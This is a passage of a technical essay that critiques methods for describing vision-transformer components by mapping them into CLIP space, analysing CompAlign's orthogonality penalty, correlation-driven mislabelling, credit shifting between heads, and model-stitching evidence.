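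| MaxViT | last 20 | 156 | 2 × (48 heads + 2 MLPs + 1 convolutional block) + 2 × (24 heads + 2 MLPs + 1 convolutional block) |

The totals come from the paper, and the last column is a reconstruction from the architectures. The reconstruction matches the totals if an attention step, an MLP and a convolutional block each count as one layer, so that ten layers of DeiT are five blocks. The base version of Swin uses 32 numbers per head. Its vectors have 512 numbers in the third stage and 1,024 in the fourth, so those stages have 16 and 32 heads. For MaxViT, *MIST* (2023), another medical imaging model, lists four stages with widths of 96, 192, 384 and 768 and with two, two, five and two blocks. Each block contains a convolutional block and two pairs of attention and MLP. With 32 numbers per head, as in the MaxViT that *Learning to see R-parity violating scalar top decays* (2024) applies to particle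 physics, the last four blocks have exactly 156 components in 20 layers.

The reconstruction also shows that the analysis covers only six of Swin's 24 blocks. For a standard 224 by 224 pixel image, the grid in Swin's last stage is 7 by 7, the size of a single window. The 64 heads in that stage therefore attend to the whole image, as DeiT heads do, and only the other 64 heads in the analysis attend within windows smaller than the image.

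Everything from the earlier layers goes into one leftover vector, $c_{\text{init}}$, so that

$$z=c_{\text{init}}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i ,$$

where $N$ is now the number of components. Balasubramanian and colleagues chose the late layers after ablating each model's layers one after another from the end, which showed that the first few contribute little directly. The same experiment suggests that the leftover vector isn't negligible, though. In the models trained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet reached zero only after more than half the layers were gone. Ten layers are fewer than half of DeiT's 24, so with all 65 components replaced by their averages, the model would still classify some images correctly. The information it used for that must be in $c_{\text{init}}$, where no head gets credit for it. DINOv2 is a better fit for the method, since its accuracy fell to zero within the last few layers.

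The paper also names the restriction to the last few layers as a limitation. It leaves open whether particular directions or subspaces within a component's contribution correspond to particular properties. A head that responds to both colour and shape might do so along two separate directions, but a method that works with whole components can't show whether it does.

### One shared map

With the contributions in hand, the simplest way to get them into CLIP space is a single linear map $f$, trained on the final vector in the manner of Moayeri and colleagues. Linearity takes care of the rest:

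$$f(z)=f\Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)=\sum_i f(c_i).$$

Suppose, to continue the example, that CLIP space had two dimensions and the map sent $(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)$ to $(x_1-x_3,\;x_2-x_4)$. It would send the starting value, the two heads and the MLP to $(0,-1)$, $(1.5,0)$, $(-0.5,1)$ and $(1,2)$. These add up to $(2,2)$, the same point to which the map sends the output $(1,1,-1,-1)$. If an aligner has a fixed offset, like the one that Moayeri and colleagues trained, the offset has to be added to the sum once, as a separate term, instead of once per component.

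The earlier aligner can be applied to components as well as to the final representation, since the equation above holds for any linear map. Balasubramanian and colleagues write that it can't, which is too strong, and they use a single map as a baseline themselves. The descriptions it gives of components may still be poor, because a shared map is trained only on complete feature vectors, and a single head's contribution may look quite unlike any of them.

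### CompAlign

CompAlign gives every component its own map $f_i$ and trains all the maps together. Only the sum has a target, namely CLIP's vector $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ for the same image, because CLIP has no counterpart to, say, the third head in DeiT's tenth layer. The maps minimise

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\;z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i\big\|f_i^{\top}f_i-I\big\|_F ,$$

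where $\mathbb E$ is the average over images, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

The first term, the alignment loss, is zero when the mapped contributions add up to a vector that points the same way as CLIP's. Unlike the squared error that Moayeri and colleagues minimised, it ignores length. Reproducing the average CLIP vector also counts towards the cosine but not towards $R^2$, so fits on the two measures aren't comparable.

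The alignment loss doesn't constrain the maps individually, because two very different sets of maps can produce the same sum and therefore the same loss. Only the second term, the orthogonality penalty, applies to each map separately. The penalty for a map is zero exactly when the map preserves all lengths and angles. Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The authors reason that a component that mostly encodes shape should still do so after translation, and that a strong component shouldn't become weaker than a weak one. They prove that maps which never change the order of lengths, within a component or between components, must all be orthogonal maps multiplied by the same constant. The penalty pushes the maps towards this form but doesn't enforce it.

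CompAlign gives each component its own map $f_i$, so if two heads contribute the same vector, it can translate one towards "beach" and the other towards "forest". It can do this even though the two contributions have the same effect on DeiT's answer, since the classifier receives only their sum. A shared map would give both the same translation. However, separate maps can match CLIP's vectors more closely, because a shared map is the special case in which all the $f_i$ are equal.

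Separate maps give CompAlign much more freedom than a single shared map. A map from DeiT's 768 numbers to the 512 of a base-size CLIP model has 393,216 entries. With one map for each of the 65 components and one for $c_{\text{init}}$, CompAlign would train 66 maps, or about 26 million entries. Much of this freedom has no effect on the alignment loss. A DeiT head produces only 64 numbers before the multiplication by $W_o$, so its contributions lie, apart from an offset, in a 64-dimensional subspace, and what the head's map does outside that subspace doesn't change the loss. Counting 64 dimensions for each of the 60 heads and 768 for each MLP and for the leftover vector, the separate maps still use about 8,400 numbers per image, eleven times as many as a shared map.

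### Training settings and the choice of images

Training the maps requires no labels and little computation. Balasubramanian and colleagues used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and $\lambda=1/768$, and went through the images at most once. Most of the experiments ran on a single graphics card, and most of the computing time went into calculating the contributions and training the maps.

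They tuned these settings loosely on DeiT and kept them for every other model, and they say more careful tuning might give better results. They tuned for cosine similarity to CLIP's vectors, which measures how well the sum of the parts matches but doesn't directly measure whether each part keeps its role. The chosen $\lambda$ may therefore be too small or too large to preserve those roles, particularly for Swin, whose final vector has 1,024 numbers instead of 768.

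The main text says only that CompAlign's maps were trained on ImageNet. According to the appendix, they were trained on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally reserve for testing. The first version of the paper, which Balasubramanian and colleagues posted in June 2024, has the same sentence. The paper uses the validation images again to score how strongly each component responds to features such as colour or location, and to retrieve example images for those features.

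Those scores and examples therefore come from the same images the maps were fitted to, whereas Moayeri and colleagues fitted their aligner on the training images and measured it on others. It is hard to judge how much this matters. With 26 million entries and 50,000 images, some overfitting is plausible, and it would make the mapped contributions agree with CLIP better on these images than on new ones. But a single pass over the data limits how much the maps can memorise. Fitting on the validation images also has an advantage, because DeiT and DINO had already trained on the training images and may produce unusual features for them. Setting aside 10,000 of the validation images for scoring would have had almost no downside.

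## What a linear map can lose, add or reassign

Scoring the maps on new images would guard against overfitting, but a linear map can misdescribe a component even with unlimited training data. It can drop a signal that the encoder carries, label a component with something the encoder never represented, or credit one head with what another contributes. Elementary algebra shows that these errors are possible, but finding out how often they occur in real encoders requires experiments.

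### Signals that disappear

A matrix that turns 768 numbers into 512 sends at least 256 independent directions to zero, so the description omits whatever a component contributes along them. CLIP's own projection does this too. In the base model with 16-pixel patches, the image encoder uses 768 numbers per token and the shared space has 512, according to *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022). Nothing CLIP's projection discards can affect CLIP's image vector, but an aligner may discard information that affects DeiT's answer.

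Least squares can also drop a signal when there is plenty of room for it. Suppose an encoder's features consist of two uncorrelated signals, the type of animal (variance 1) and the fine texture of its fur (variance 9), and CLIP's features record only the type. With uncorrelated signals, the weight that least squares gives each one is

$$\text{weight}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{signal},\,\text{CLIP feature})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{signal})},$$

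which is zero for the fur. The map into CLIP space has an $R^2$ of 1, a perfect fit, although nine tenths of the encoder's variation has vanished. A map in the other direction, from CLIP to the encoder, would have an $R^2$ of only 0.1. The fit into CLIP space measures how much of CLIP's variation the encoder can predict, so it can't reveal this kind of loss. The reverse fit can.

Real encoders separate images in ways that CLIP doesn't. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) compared how CLIP and DINOv2 group photographs from ten ImageNet classes that had words pasted over them. CLIP's main clusters followed the words, while DINOv2's followed the visual content and included some clusters that CLIP failed to distinguish. An aligner trained on such images would learn to ignore much of the visual difference between those clusters. It might keep some of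 it, because clusters reflect the strongest directions in a space and CLIP may record the same distinction more weakly.

The loss may also be systematic. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared 44 vision and language models and split their representations into a shared part, which lines up across models under a linear map, and a private remainder, which doesn't. They give DINO's fine-grained visual understanding as an example of what the remainder may hold. If they are right, a map into CLIP space tends to keep what DINO has in common with CLIP and drop what is distinctive. That would make it harder to use the map to learn how training without language changes a model.

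Canizales and colleagues tested for loss more directly by mapping features into CLIP space and back, but their results need to be compared with a baseline. The score for horns fell by 0.12 in their small ResNet, but by 0.25 for CLIP's own features, which should lose little in the mapping. The drop in the ResNet may therefore have little to do with any difference between the ResNet and CLIP.

### Labels that come from correlations

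Least squares predicts CLIP's features from anything that correlates with them. Imagine an encoder that records only whether a photograph contains grass, as $g=1$ or $g=-1$, and an axis in CLIP space that records in the same way whether it contains a cow, as $y$. Of 100 training photographs, 45 show a cow on grass, 45 show neither, 5 show only grass and 5 show only a cow. Both signals have mean 0 and variance 1, and they agree on 90 photographs and disagree on 10, so their correlation is $0.9-0.1=0.8$. Then

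$$\text{slope}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}=0.8,\qquad R^2=0.8^2=0.64 .$$

The map places every photograph with grass at 0.8 on the cow axis, including a photograph of an empty meadow, which CLIP places at −1. If the pool of texts includes "a cow" but nothing about grass, TextSpan will label the grass component "a cow".

An ordinary check would not expose the mistake. An $R^2$ of 0.64 is within the range that Moayeri and colleagues measured for real encoders. Classifying the photographs as "cow" or "no cow" by the sign of the mapped value would give 90% accuracy, even though the encoder has no cow signal. All the errors would be on the ten photographs that show grass or a cow but not both.

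Moayeri and colleagues write that an affine aligner "minimally changes the content" of a representation. This is true of the example in one sense, since the mapped value is the grass signal times 0.8 and contains nothing new about the image. But the map puts that signal on the wrong axis, so the signal gets the wrong label.

Adding texts about grass to the pool helps less than one might expect. Suppose CLIP space also has a grass axis, at right angles to the cow axis. The map now sends the grass signal to $(1,\,0.8)$, and TextSpan's first round looks like this:

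| Text | Direction (grass, cow) | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|
| "a cow on grass" | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.62 |
| "grass" | (1, 0) | 1 |
| "a cow" | (0, 1) | 0.64 |

The cow is still in the label.

The map can still put weight on the grass signal when the encoder has its own cow signal, if the cow signal is noisy. If we add a second signal equal to $y$ plus independent noise of variance 1, the regression equations become $w_g+0.8\,w_c=0.8$ and $0.8\,w_g+2\,w_c=1$. The grass signal then gets a weight of 0.59 and the cow signal only 0.26. The weight on grass falls to zero only when the cow signal has no noise, so wrong labels of this kind are most likely for concepts the encoder represents poorly.

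A practical remedy is to train the aligner on images where the correlated things appear separately, such as cows on beaches and empty meadows. The aligner needs no labels, so this should be fairly easy for correlations someone has thought of. Moayeri and colleagues also suggest, as future work, an aligner that uses no images: a matrix that reproduces the encoder's own classifier when combined with CLIP's text vectors for the class names. Correlations between grass and cows in the aligner's training images would then no longer matter. However, DINO has no such classifier, and an exact solution may not exist when CLIP space has fewer dimensions than the encoder.

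### Credit that moves between components

CompAlign's separate maps create a further problem, because its alignment loss compares only the sum of the mapped contributions with CLIP's vector. If two heads contribute the same vector $c$ for every image, then for any linear map $D$,

$$(f_1+D)(c)+(f_2-D)(c)=f_1(c)+f_2(c).$$

One can move any amount of credit from one head to the other without changing the sum.

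Suppose each head contributes a single number $s$, which is high for beach photographs, and CLIP space has one axis for sand and one for sea. CLIP's vector is $(s,s)$, and "a beach" lies halfway between the two axes. The table shows where four pairs of maps send $s=1$.

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum | Alignment loss | Orthogonality penalty | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | "sand", "sea" |
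| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | "sea", "sand" |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 1.41) | 0 | 0 | "a beach", "a beach" |
| (2, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | "a beach", "sand" |

The two heads do the same thing, so the only accurate labeling is "a beach" for both. CompAlign's penalty excludes the last pair of maps, but it can't be used to choose among the others.

The random initial weights may determine which of them training produces. Both maps receive the same input and the alignment loss depends only on their sum, so this loss changes both maps by the same amount at every step. Without the penalty, the difference between the two maps would therefore stay the same throughout training.

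Real heads are rarely exact copies of each other, but when their contributions are similar, moving credit between them changes the loss very little. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that many components encode the same feature, particularly in models trained on ImageNet, so such near-ties are probably common in DeiT, Swin and DINO. Training the maps several times from different random starting values and comparing the labels would show how much this affects them. The paper gives no error bars, although the training takes little enough compute to repeat.

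A shared map avoids this problem, but it is still open to losing signals and to labels that come from correlations.

### The theorem behind the orthogonality penalty

Balasubramanian and colleagues justify their penalty with a theorem about lengths. They want the translation never to reverse the order of two lengths, and they state this as two conditions:

- **Within a component:** if $\|u\|\le\|v\|$, then $\|f_i(u)\|\le\|f_i(v)\|$.
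- **Between components:** if $\|u\|\le\|v\|$, then $\|f_i(u)\|\le\|f_j(v)\|$.

Theorem 1 states that if both conditions hold for all vectors and all components, then $f_i^{\top}f_i=kI$ for every $i$, with the same constant $k$. Every map is then an orthogonal map multiplied by the same number. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two vectors of equal length. Each is at most as long as the other, so the first condition applies in both directions, and the mapped vectors must also have equal length.
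2. It follows that $f_i$ gives every vector of length 1 the same new length, $c_i$. Because $f_i$ is linear, $\|f_i(u)\|=c_i\|u\|$ for every $u$.
3. Apply the second condition to a vector and itself, once with $i$ before $j$ and once the other way round. This gives $c_i\le c_j$ and $c_j\le c_i$, so all components share one constant $c$.
4. Lengths determine inner products, because $u^{\top}v=\tfrac14\big(\|u+v\|^2-\|u-v\|^2\big)$. Applying this to the mapped vectors gives $f_i(u)^{\top}f_i(v)=c^2\,u^{\top}v$ for all $u$ and $v$, which is possible only if $f_i^{\top}f_i=c^2I$. So $k=c^2$.

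The printed proof mistakenly has a plus sign where step 4 has a minus. With a plus, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 would have an inner product of 1 instead of 0. The theorem is still correct.

### Whether the order of lengths is worth preserving

The theorem is about lengths, not meanings. A quarter turn in a plane satisfies both conditions but moves the shape axis to where the texture axis was. Sending the grass signal to the cow axis with a slope of 1 also preserves every length. Orthogonality doesn't prevent wrong labels, so the maps still depend on the alignment loss, with all its correlations, to match directions to words.

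The argument for preserving the order of lengths is that a component's main role should stay its main role. This assumes that the signal with the most variance is the most important one, and there is good evidence against that. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer used a linear classifier to give a yes-or-no answer for each. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before, and the hard one only around 5%. The experiments come from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which defines the variance explained as the $R^2$ of a regression from a feature's value to the representation.

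Part of the gap came from the order of learning, and it narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first. They also report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks. A perfectly orthogonal map would preserve such a bias in CLIP space, so TextSpan, which selects texts by variance, would list the easy feature first.

Lengths are also partly arbitrary. Doubling a number in DeiT's final vector and halving the classifier's weights for it leaves every prediction the same but changes the lengths, and possibly their order. A condition based on how each contribution affects the model's predictions would avoid this problem, at least for encoders with a classifier.

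Shang and colleagues aligned models using only orthogonal maps. They averaged the representations of each concept's images and compared the step from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog, in two vision models. The average cosine similarity between the steps was 0.73, compared with almost zero for untrained networks. This suggests that an orthogonal map can match a good deal of meaning across models. But they first whitened each space, rescaling it so that all directions had equal variance, and this erases the differences in strength that CompAlign is meant to preserve. Their result therefore supports the view that directions correspond across models, but leaves open whether the strengths of those directions do too.

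### When CLIP space is too small

If CLIP space has fewer dimensions than the encoder's space, the two conditions can hold only if every map sends everything to zero. Some nonzero vector $u$ must have $f_i(u)=0$, so $c_i$ is zero by step 2 of the proof, and every map is zero by step 3. This applies to DeiT, which has 768 dimensions, if the target is the base-size CLIP model, which has 512. A larger CLIP model with a 768-dimensional space would solve the problem for DeiT but not for Swin, which has 1,024.

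Single heads are less affected. A DeiT head's contributions vary within only 64 dimensions, so its map could preserve all their lengths and discard other directions. An MLP's contributions can vary in all 768 dimensions, so its map has to shrink some of them or send them to zero.

CompAlign's penalty is soft, so its guarantee depends on how small the penalty gets. If $\|f_i^{\top}f_i-I\|_F=\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon<1$, the map multiplies lengths by a factor between $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}$. The map therefore preserves the order of two lengths within a component if the longer is more than $\sqrt{(1+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)}$ times the shorter.

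| Penalty $\varepsilon$ of a map | Ratio of lengths above which the order is safe |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.6 | 2 |
| 1 or more | no guarantee |

For a map from 768 to 512 dimensions, $f_i^{\top}f_i-I$ has at least 256 eigenvalues equal to −1, so $\varepsilon$ is at least $\sqrt{256}=16$. The penalty then guarantees nothing about lengths over the whole space.

The penalty's weight is also small. With $\lambda=1/768$, deleting one direction from an otherwise orthogonal map adds about 0.0013 to the loss, so training will favor the deletion if it raises the average cosine similarity to CLIP by more than that. Because the norm isn't squared, a further deletion adds even less when the map already unavoidably loses directions. If the penalty is already 16 before weighting, deleting one more direction raises it only to $\sqrt{257}\approx16.03$. This adds about 0.00004 to the loss, about 32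 times less than the first deletion from an orthogonal map.

These are worst cases, and the trained maps may cause much less distortion on the vectors that components actually produce. One could check this by measuring how much each map stretches or shrinks the directions in which its component's output varies.

Aligners trained without any penalty can be far from orthogonal. Canizales and colleagues removed the concept "wheels" in CLIP space, then tried to return to the original features by reversing such an aligner algebraically. The score for wheels rose from 0.93 to 10.6 when it should have fallen, probably because the aligner had shrunk some directions so much that reversing it greatly magnified small changes. A second map, trained to predict the original features from CLIP's, lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.79.

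### Why a better fit is weak evidence

Separate maps can fit CLIP's vectors more closely than a shared map, and it is tempting to take the closer fit as a sign of a more accurate translation. The reason to resist is set out most clearly by Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. Usable information is the information that a limited family of predictors, such as all linear maps, can extract from a representation. For a family $\mathcal V$, they score how well a representation $Z_1$ predicts another, $Z_2$, as

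$$S_{\mathcal V}(Z_1\to Z_2)=1-\frac{\min_{\psi\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\,\|Z_2-\psi(Z_1)\|^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Z_2)},$$

which is $R^2$ again. They prove that if $\mathcal V$ is part of a larger family $\mathcal W$, then $S_{\mathcal V}\le S_{\mathcal W}$. The proof is short, since a search through more maps can't end with a larger smallest error. Every orthogonal map is also an affine map, so affine maps make two models look at least as similar as orthogonal maps do.

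Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 supervised networks, none of which were transformers. In every pair, affine maps gave the highest similarity, orthogonal maps with a free scale factor came second and purely orthogonal maps came last. The inequality still holds for transformers, but the size of the gaps there is unknown.

The same reasoning applies to CompAlign's separate maps. Without the penalty, they can fit the training images at least as well as a shared map can, whether or not the labels are right.

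The score also depends on the direction of the map. In the fur example, it was 1 into CLIP space and 0.1 back. Almudévar and Ortega therefore call two representations similar only if each predicts the other well, and use the lower of the two scores. They found the same asymmetry when they joined parts of different networks, which often worked better in one direction than the other. Fitting maps both ways is a good check for loss, but it doesn't protect against wrong labels, since grass and cows predict each other equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.64.

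Another of their results is that if two representations are interchangeable for a fine-grained task, they are also interchangeable for any coarser version of it, but the reverse need not hold. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs whose 100 classes form 20 groups, similarity was almost always at least as high for the groups as for the classes. Good zero-shot accuracy on 17 broad categories after translation is therefore weak evidence that the translation preserved finer differences, such as those between breeds of dog.

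Linear fitting can also make encoders look more like the target than they are. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) fitted linear maps from a range of models to VICE, a representation derived from people's judgments of which objects are alike. The fitting moved the pattern of distances between objects towards VICE's in every model, and the study links large shifts to difficulty identifying which model had produced a set of simulated answers. Components of DeiT and DINO may likewise resemble CLIP's more closely after being mapped into CLIP space, so a resemblance found there is poor evidence that training without language produces the same kinds of components.

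## Tests where the right description is known

To detect an aligner's errors, researchers need components whose correct descriptions they already know. DeiT has such components because its classifier has a vector for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These vectors lie in the same space as the components' contributions, so TextSpan can select from them to describe a component in class names without an aligner. Balasubramanian and colleagues used these descriptions to check their aligners.

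### The DeiT reference test

For each component, TextSpan picked the ten classes whose vectors accounted for most of the variance in that component's contributions. The researchers then mapped the contributions into CLIP space and ran TextSpan again with CLIP's text vectors for the same 1,000 class names. The match rate is the fraction of the first ten names that also appear in the second list, averaged over components.

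| Maps into CLIP space | Match rate | Cosine distance to CLIP's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One shared map | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no orthogonality penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with the penalty (CompAlign) | 0.185 | 0.17 |

The best method recovers fewer than two names in ten, which is still far better than the match rate of 0.01 expected from drawing ten names at random from 1,000. Random names are a weak baseline, though, because TextSpan may choose the same few classes for many components, and some matches would then have nothing to do with the particular component. Comparing each translated list with the reference list of a different component would show how many matches arise this way, but the paper doesn't report this.

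The paper does print the lists for one randomly chosen component. Its reference names are wardrobe, medicine cabinet, window shade, desk, barbershop, refrigerator, library, shoji screen, bathtub and dining table, so it evidently responds to interiors. The translated lists look like this when sorted by how well they fit:

| Maps | Exact matches | Other indoor things and places | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
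| One shared map | dining table, medicine cabinet | home theater, bookstore | gyromitra (a mushroom), drumstick, Samoyed, muzzle, park bench, tusker |
| Separate, no penalty | barbershop, dining table | bookcase, microwave oven, bassinet, sink, window screen | snorkel, red wolf, disc brake |
| CompAlign | bathtub, dining table, shoji screen | filing cabinet, bakery, bookstore | snorkel, red wolf, gyromitra, Norwich terrier |

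Exact matching is too harsh here, since it counts "bookstore" as a miss when the reference has "library". TextSpan's greedy procedure makes this worse, because choosing "filing cabinet" instead of "wardrobe" early on can change every later choice. TextSpan also ignores sign, so "red wolf" may mark the far end of an axis that runs from furniture to animals. The label would then mislead readers even though the direction is right.

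On a looser count of indoor things, the separate maps without the penalty get seven out of ten for this component and CompAlign gets six. One component isn't enough to tell which is better, but the ranking may depend on how one scores the lists. It would be fairer to skip the greedy selection and compare the component's variance along all 1,000 class directions before and after translation.

The penalty gives only a small advantage. If the test covered the 65 components of the paper's later analysis, the increase from 0.155 to 0.185 is about 20 extra matches among 650 names. Treating the names as independent gives a standard error of about 13 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. Switching from one shared map to separate maps adds about 49 matches, which is too many to dismiss as chance. Separate maps can shift credit between components without changing the fit, but in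 DeiT they apparently help more than they hurt.

Some mismatch would remain even with a perfect aligner. DeiT's vector for "wardrobe" was trained to separate wardrobes from 999 other classes, while CLIP's was trained to match captions with pictures. The two sets of vectors can overlap in different ways, which would lead TextSpan to choose different names. One could estimate the best achievable match rate by training an ImageNet classifier on CLIP's own image vectors and comparing TextSpan's choices from that classifier with its choices from CLIP's text vectors. This comparison involves no aligner, so any disagreement would come from the two vocabularies. A rate of 0.185 would be good if the best achievable rate were 0.3, but poor if it were 0.9.

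Two other features of the test limit how far its results generalise. The researchers tuned their settings on DeiT, which probably gives DeiT an advantage, and they don't report the test for Swin or MaxViT, although both also have class vectors. The reference contains only ImageNet classes, so the test doesn't cover the colour, texture and pattern labels that the paper later assigns to components.

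The test isn't available for DINO and DINOv2, because self-supervised models have no class vectors. Training a linear classifier on the frozen model's output would create some, and TextSpan could then use them. The resulting names would describe how a component helps a classifier that wasn't part of the model's own training. They would still be useful for catching errors in the aligner, because the classifier and the components share one space.

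### Joining networks that have nothing in common

Another way to check a translator is to give it a representation that can't contain the information in question. Researchers have done this with model stitching, which joins the first part of one network (the sender) to the last part of another (the receiver) through a small trained layer, while both networks stay frozen. When the combination classifies as accurately as the receiver alone, people have often concluded that the two networks represent similar information.

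In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested that conclusion on coloured versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their stitch was a linear map, the same at every position in the image, with a normalisation step before and after it. In the clearest experiment, the sender had learned to sort plain patches of colour into ten classes without ever seeing a digit, and the receiver had learned to recognise digits only in grey. The researchers trained and tested the stitch only on colour patches, so it could not pass on any information about digits.

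The stitched model was 100% accurate at every layer tested, while the receiver was 99.0% accurate on its own digits. The stitch had simply learned to map each colour to the receiver's representation of a particular digit.

They then replaced the sender with clustered noise. They chose a random point for each class in the space of the receiver's hidden layer, scattered 6,000 training examples around each point, and trained a stitch on these examples. The stitch worked for digit classifiers and for a much larger ImageNet network. The table gives some of the results. The receiver's own accuracy is always measured on the task it was trained for.

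| Sender | Receiver | Accuracy through the stitch | Receiver's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-only network | grey digits | 100% at every layer | 99.0% |
| Noise in 10 clusters | grey digits | 99.7% at one middle layer | 98% |
| Noise in 1,000 clusters | ImageNet | under 5% before the first two blocks, 96.6% before the third, 100% later | 76.1% |
| ImageNet network, 10 classes | birdsong | 15.4% before the first block, 88.4% before the last layer | 78.0% |

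Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching succeeds when the sender's representations form well-separated clusters, regardless of what the clusters represent. In support of this, accuracy on the digit receiver fell from 99.7% to 96.0% as they spread the noise more widely around each point.

One experiment is especially worrying for anyone who wants to describe components with text. A network was stitched to itself with every label moved up by one, so that the second half had to answer "8" when the first half had processed a 7. In the later layers, the stitch did this without loss. A linear layer can thus attach the wrong name to every class in a representation without lowering the accuracy.

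Penalising the size of the stitch's weights didn't solve the problem. A penalty light enough to let a colour network be stitched to itself also let it be stitched to a digit network, and heavier penalties damaged both stitches.

### Does matching vectors directly avoid the problem?

There is a good reply to all this on behalf of aligners. Smith and colleagues trained their stitches on class labels, so the stitch was free to produce any vector that led to the right answer. An aligner has to reproduce CLIP's vector for the same image, which is a much stricter requirement. If $f$ is the sender up to the join, $g$ the receiver up to the join, $g_{\text{rest}}$ the remainder of the receiver and $T$ the stitch, the two objectives are

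$$\text{labels:}\ \min_T \mathbb E\big[\text{loss}\big(g_{\text{rest}}(T f(x)),\,y\big)\big],\qquad \text{direct matching:}\ \min_T \mathbb E\,\big\|T f(x)-g(x)\big\| .$$

CompAlign and the standard aligner of Moayeri and colleagues both use forms of direct matching. (The variant that learned from ImageNet class names is closer to training on labels.)

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compared the two objectives on ten small ResNets and ten small vision transformers, using tests with obvious right answers. Within one network, each layer should be most similar to itself. Between two networks that differ only in their random starting values, each layer should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other network.

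| Share of layers identified correctly | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

Direct matching does much better, and Balogh and Jelasity found out why by training detectors to distinguish the vectors a receiver's layer normally produces from unusual ones. The detectors could identify most vectors from stitches trained on labels as unusual, even though the receiver classified them well. When direct matching indicated high similarity, the detectors classified its vectors as normal.

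The perfect scores within a network are easy to achieve, since leaving the vectors unchanged gives an error of zero. In vision transformers, the architecture that matters most here, direct matching identified the corresponding layer in another network at most a quarter of the time. The other similarity measures in the study also did poorly there, perhaps because neighbouring layers of a transformer are so alike.

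Direct matching would also accept clustered noise to some extent. Consider an encoder that outputs nothing except a code for the image's class. Least squares would map each code to the average CLIP vector $\mu_c$ of the images in class $c$, and over all coordinates together the fit would be

$$R^2=\frac{\sum_c p_c\,\|\mu_c-\mu\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|z_{\text{CLIP}}-\mu\|^2},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of images in class $c$ and $\mu$ is the overall average. This is the part of CLIP's variance that lies between classes. Unlike a stitch trained on labels, the aligner would be penalised for missing the differences within a class, so it would not reach a perfect score. But the mapped code for lobsters would point towards "red" and "seafood", and for this encoder both labels would be false.

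Smith and colleagues found something similar with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They joined an encoder for pictures of clothes to a decoder for digits by minimising distances between the compressed vectors, without using labels, and the combined network turned clothes into plausible digits. The parallel with aligners is loose, because their procedure could pair any garment with any digit, whereas an aligner must match two vectors for the same photograph.

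*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on direct matching. The researchers trained a network on small photographs with added pixels whose colour gave away the class. It relied on the pixels so heavily that it did barely better than chance on ordinary photographs. They then stitched it to a normal network, using the photographs with the pixels. In the deep layers, the stitched network agreed closely with the normal one under every objective they tried, including direct matching. The deep layers matter most here because aligners start from an encoder's final vector.

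In a related experiment, neither network had been trained on images with the coloured pixels. Stitches trained with each of the objectives still made some use of these pixels, so the stitches had learned the cue from their own training images.

Their remedy is to train the stitch on synthetic images instead. For each real photograph, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender represents the noise almost exactly as it represents the photograph. The stitch is trained to match the receiver's response to these synthetic images, then tested on real ones. If the sender relies on a coloured pixel, a synthetic image needs only the right pixel for the sender to represent it as a cat. The receiver doesn't represent that image as a cat, so the stitch can't learn to match "coloured pixel" with "cat". With this training, agreement between the pixel network and the normal network fell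 to chance in the deep layers, and the stitches made little or no use of the unfamiliar pixels.

A CLIP aligner should be testable in the same way, by generating images that have the same DINO representation as photographs of cows and running CLIP on them. If CLIP placed them far from "a cow", part of the label would have to come from something DINO doesn't represent. The result might be hard to interpret, however, because Athanasiadis and colleagues also found less agreement between ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting values, and the most agreement between networks trained to resist malicious changes to the image. Ordinary networks may respond erratically to synthetic images, and CLIP might too. The paper also acknowledges that there is no definitive measure of similarity for judging the method.

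### DINO with its layers randomised

In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow tested DINOv2 and DINOv3 in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asking whether vision models and language models relate concepts to one another in the same way. They didn't use a CLIP aligner, but aligner studies could borrow their control.

Their main tool is the Jacobian lens. For each class, it finds the direction in a hidden layer that, on average, most increases the model's score for that class:

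$$v_c=J^{\top}w_c .$$

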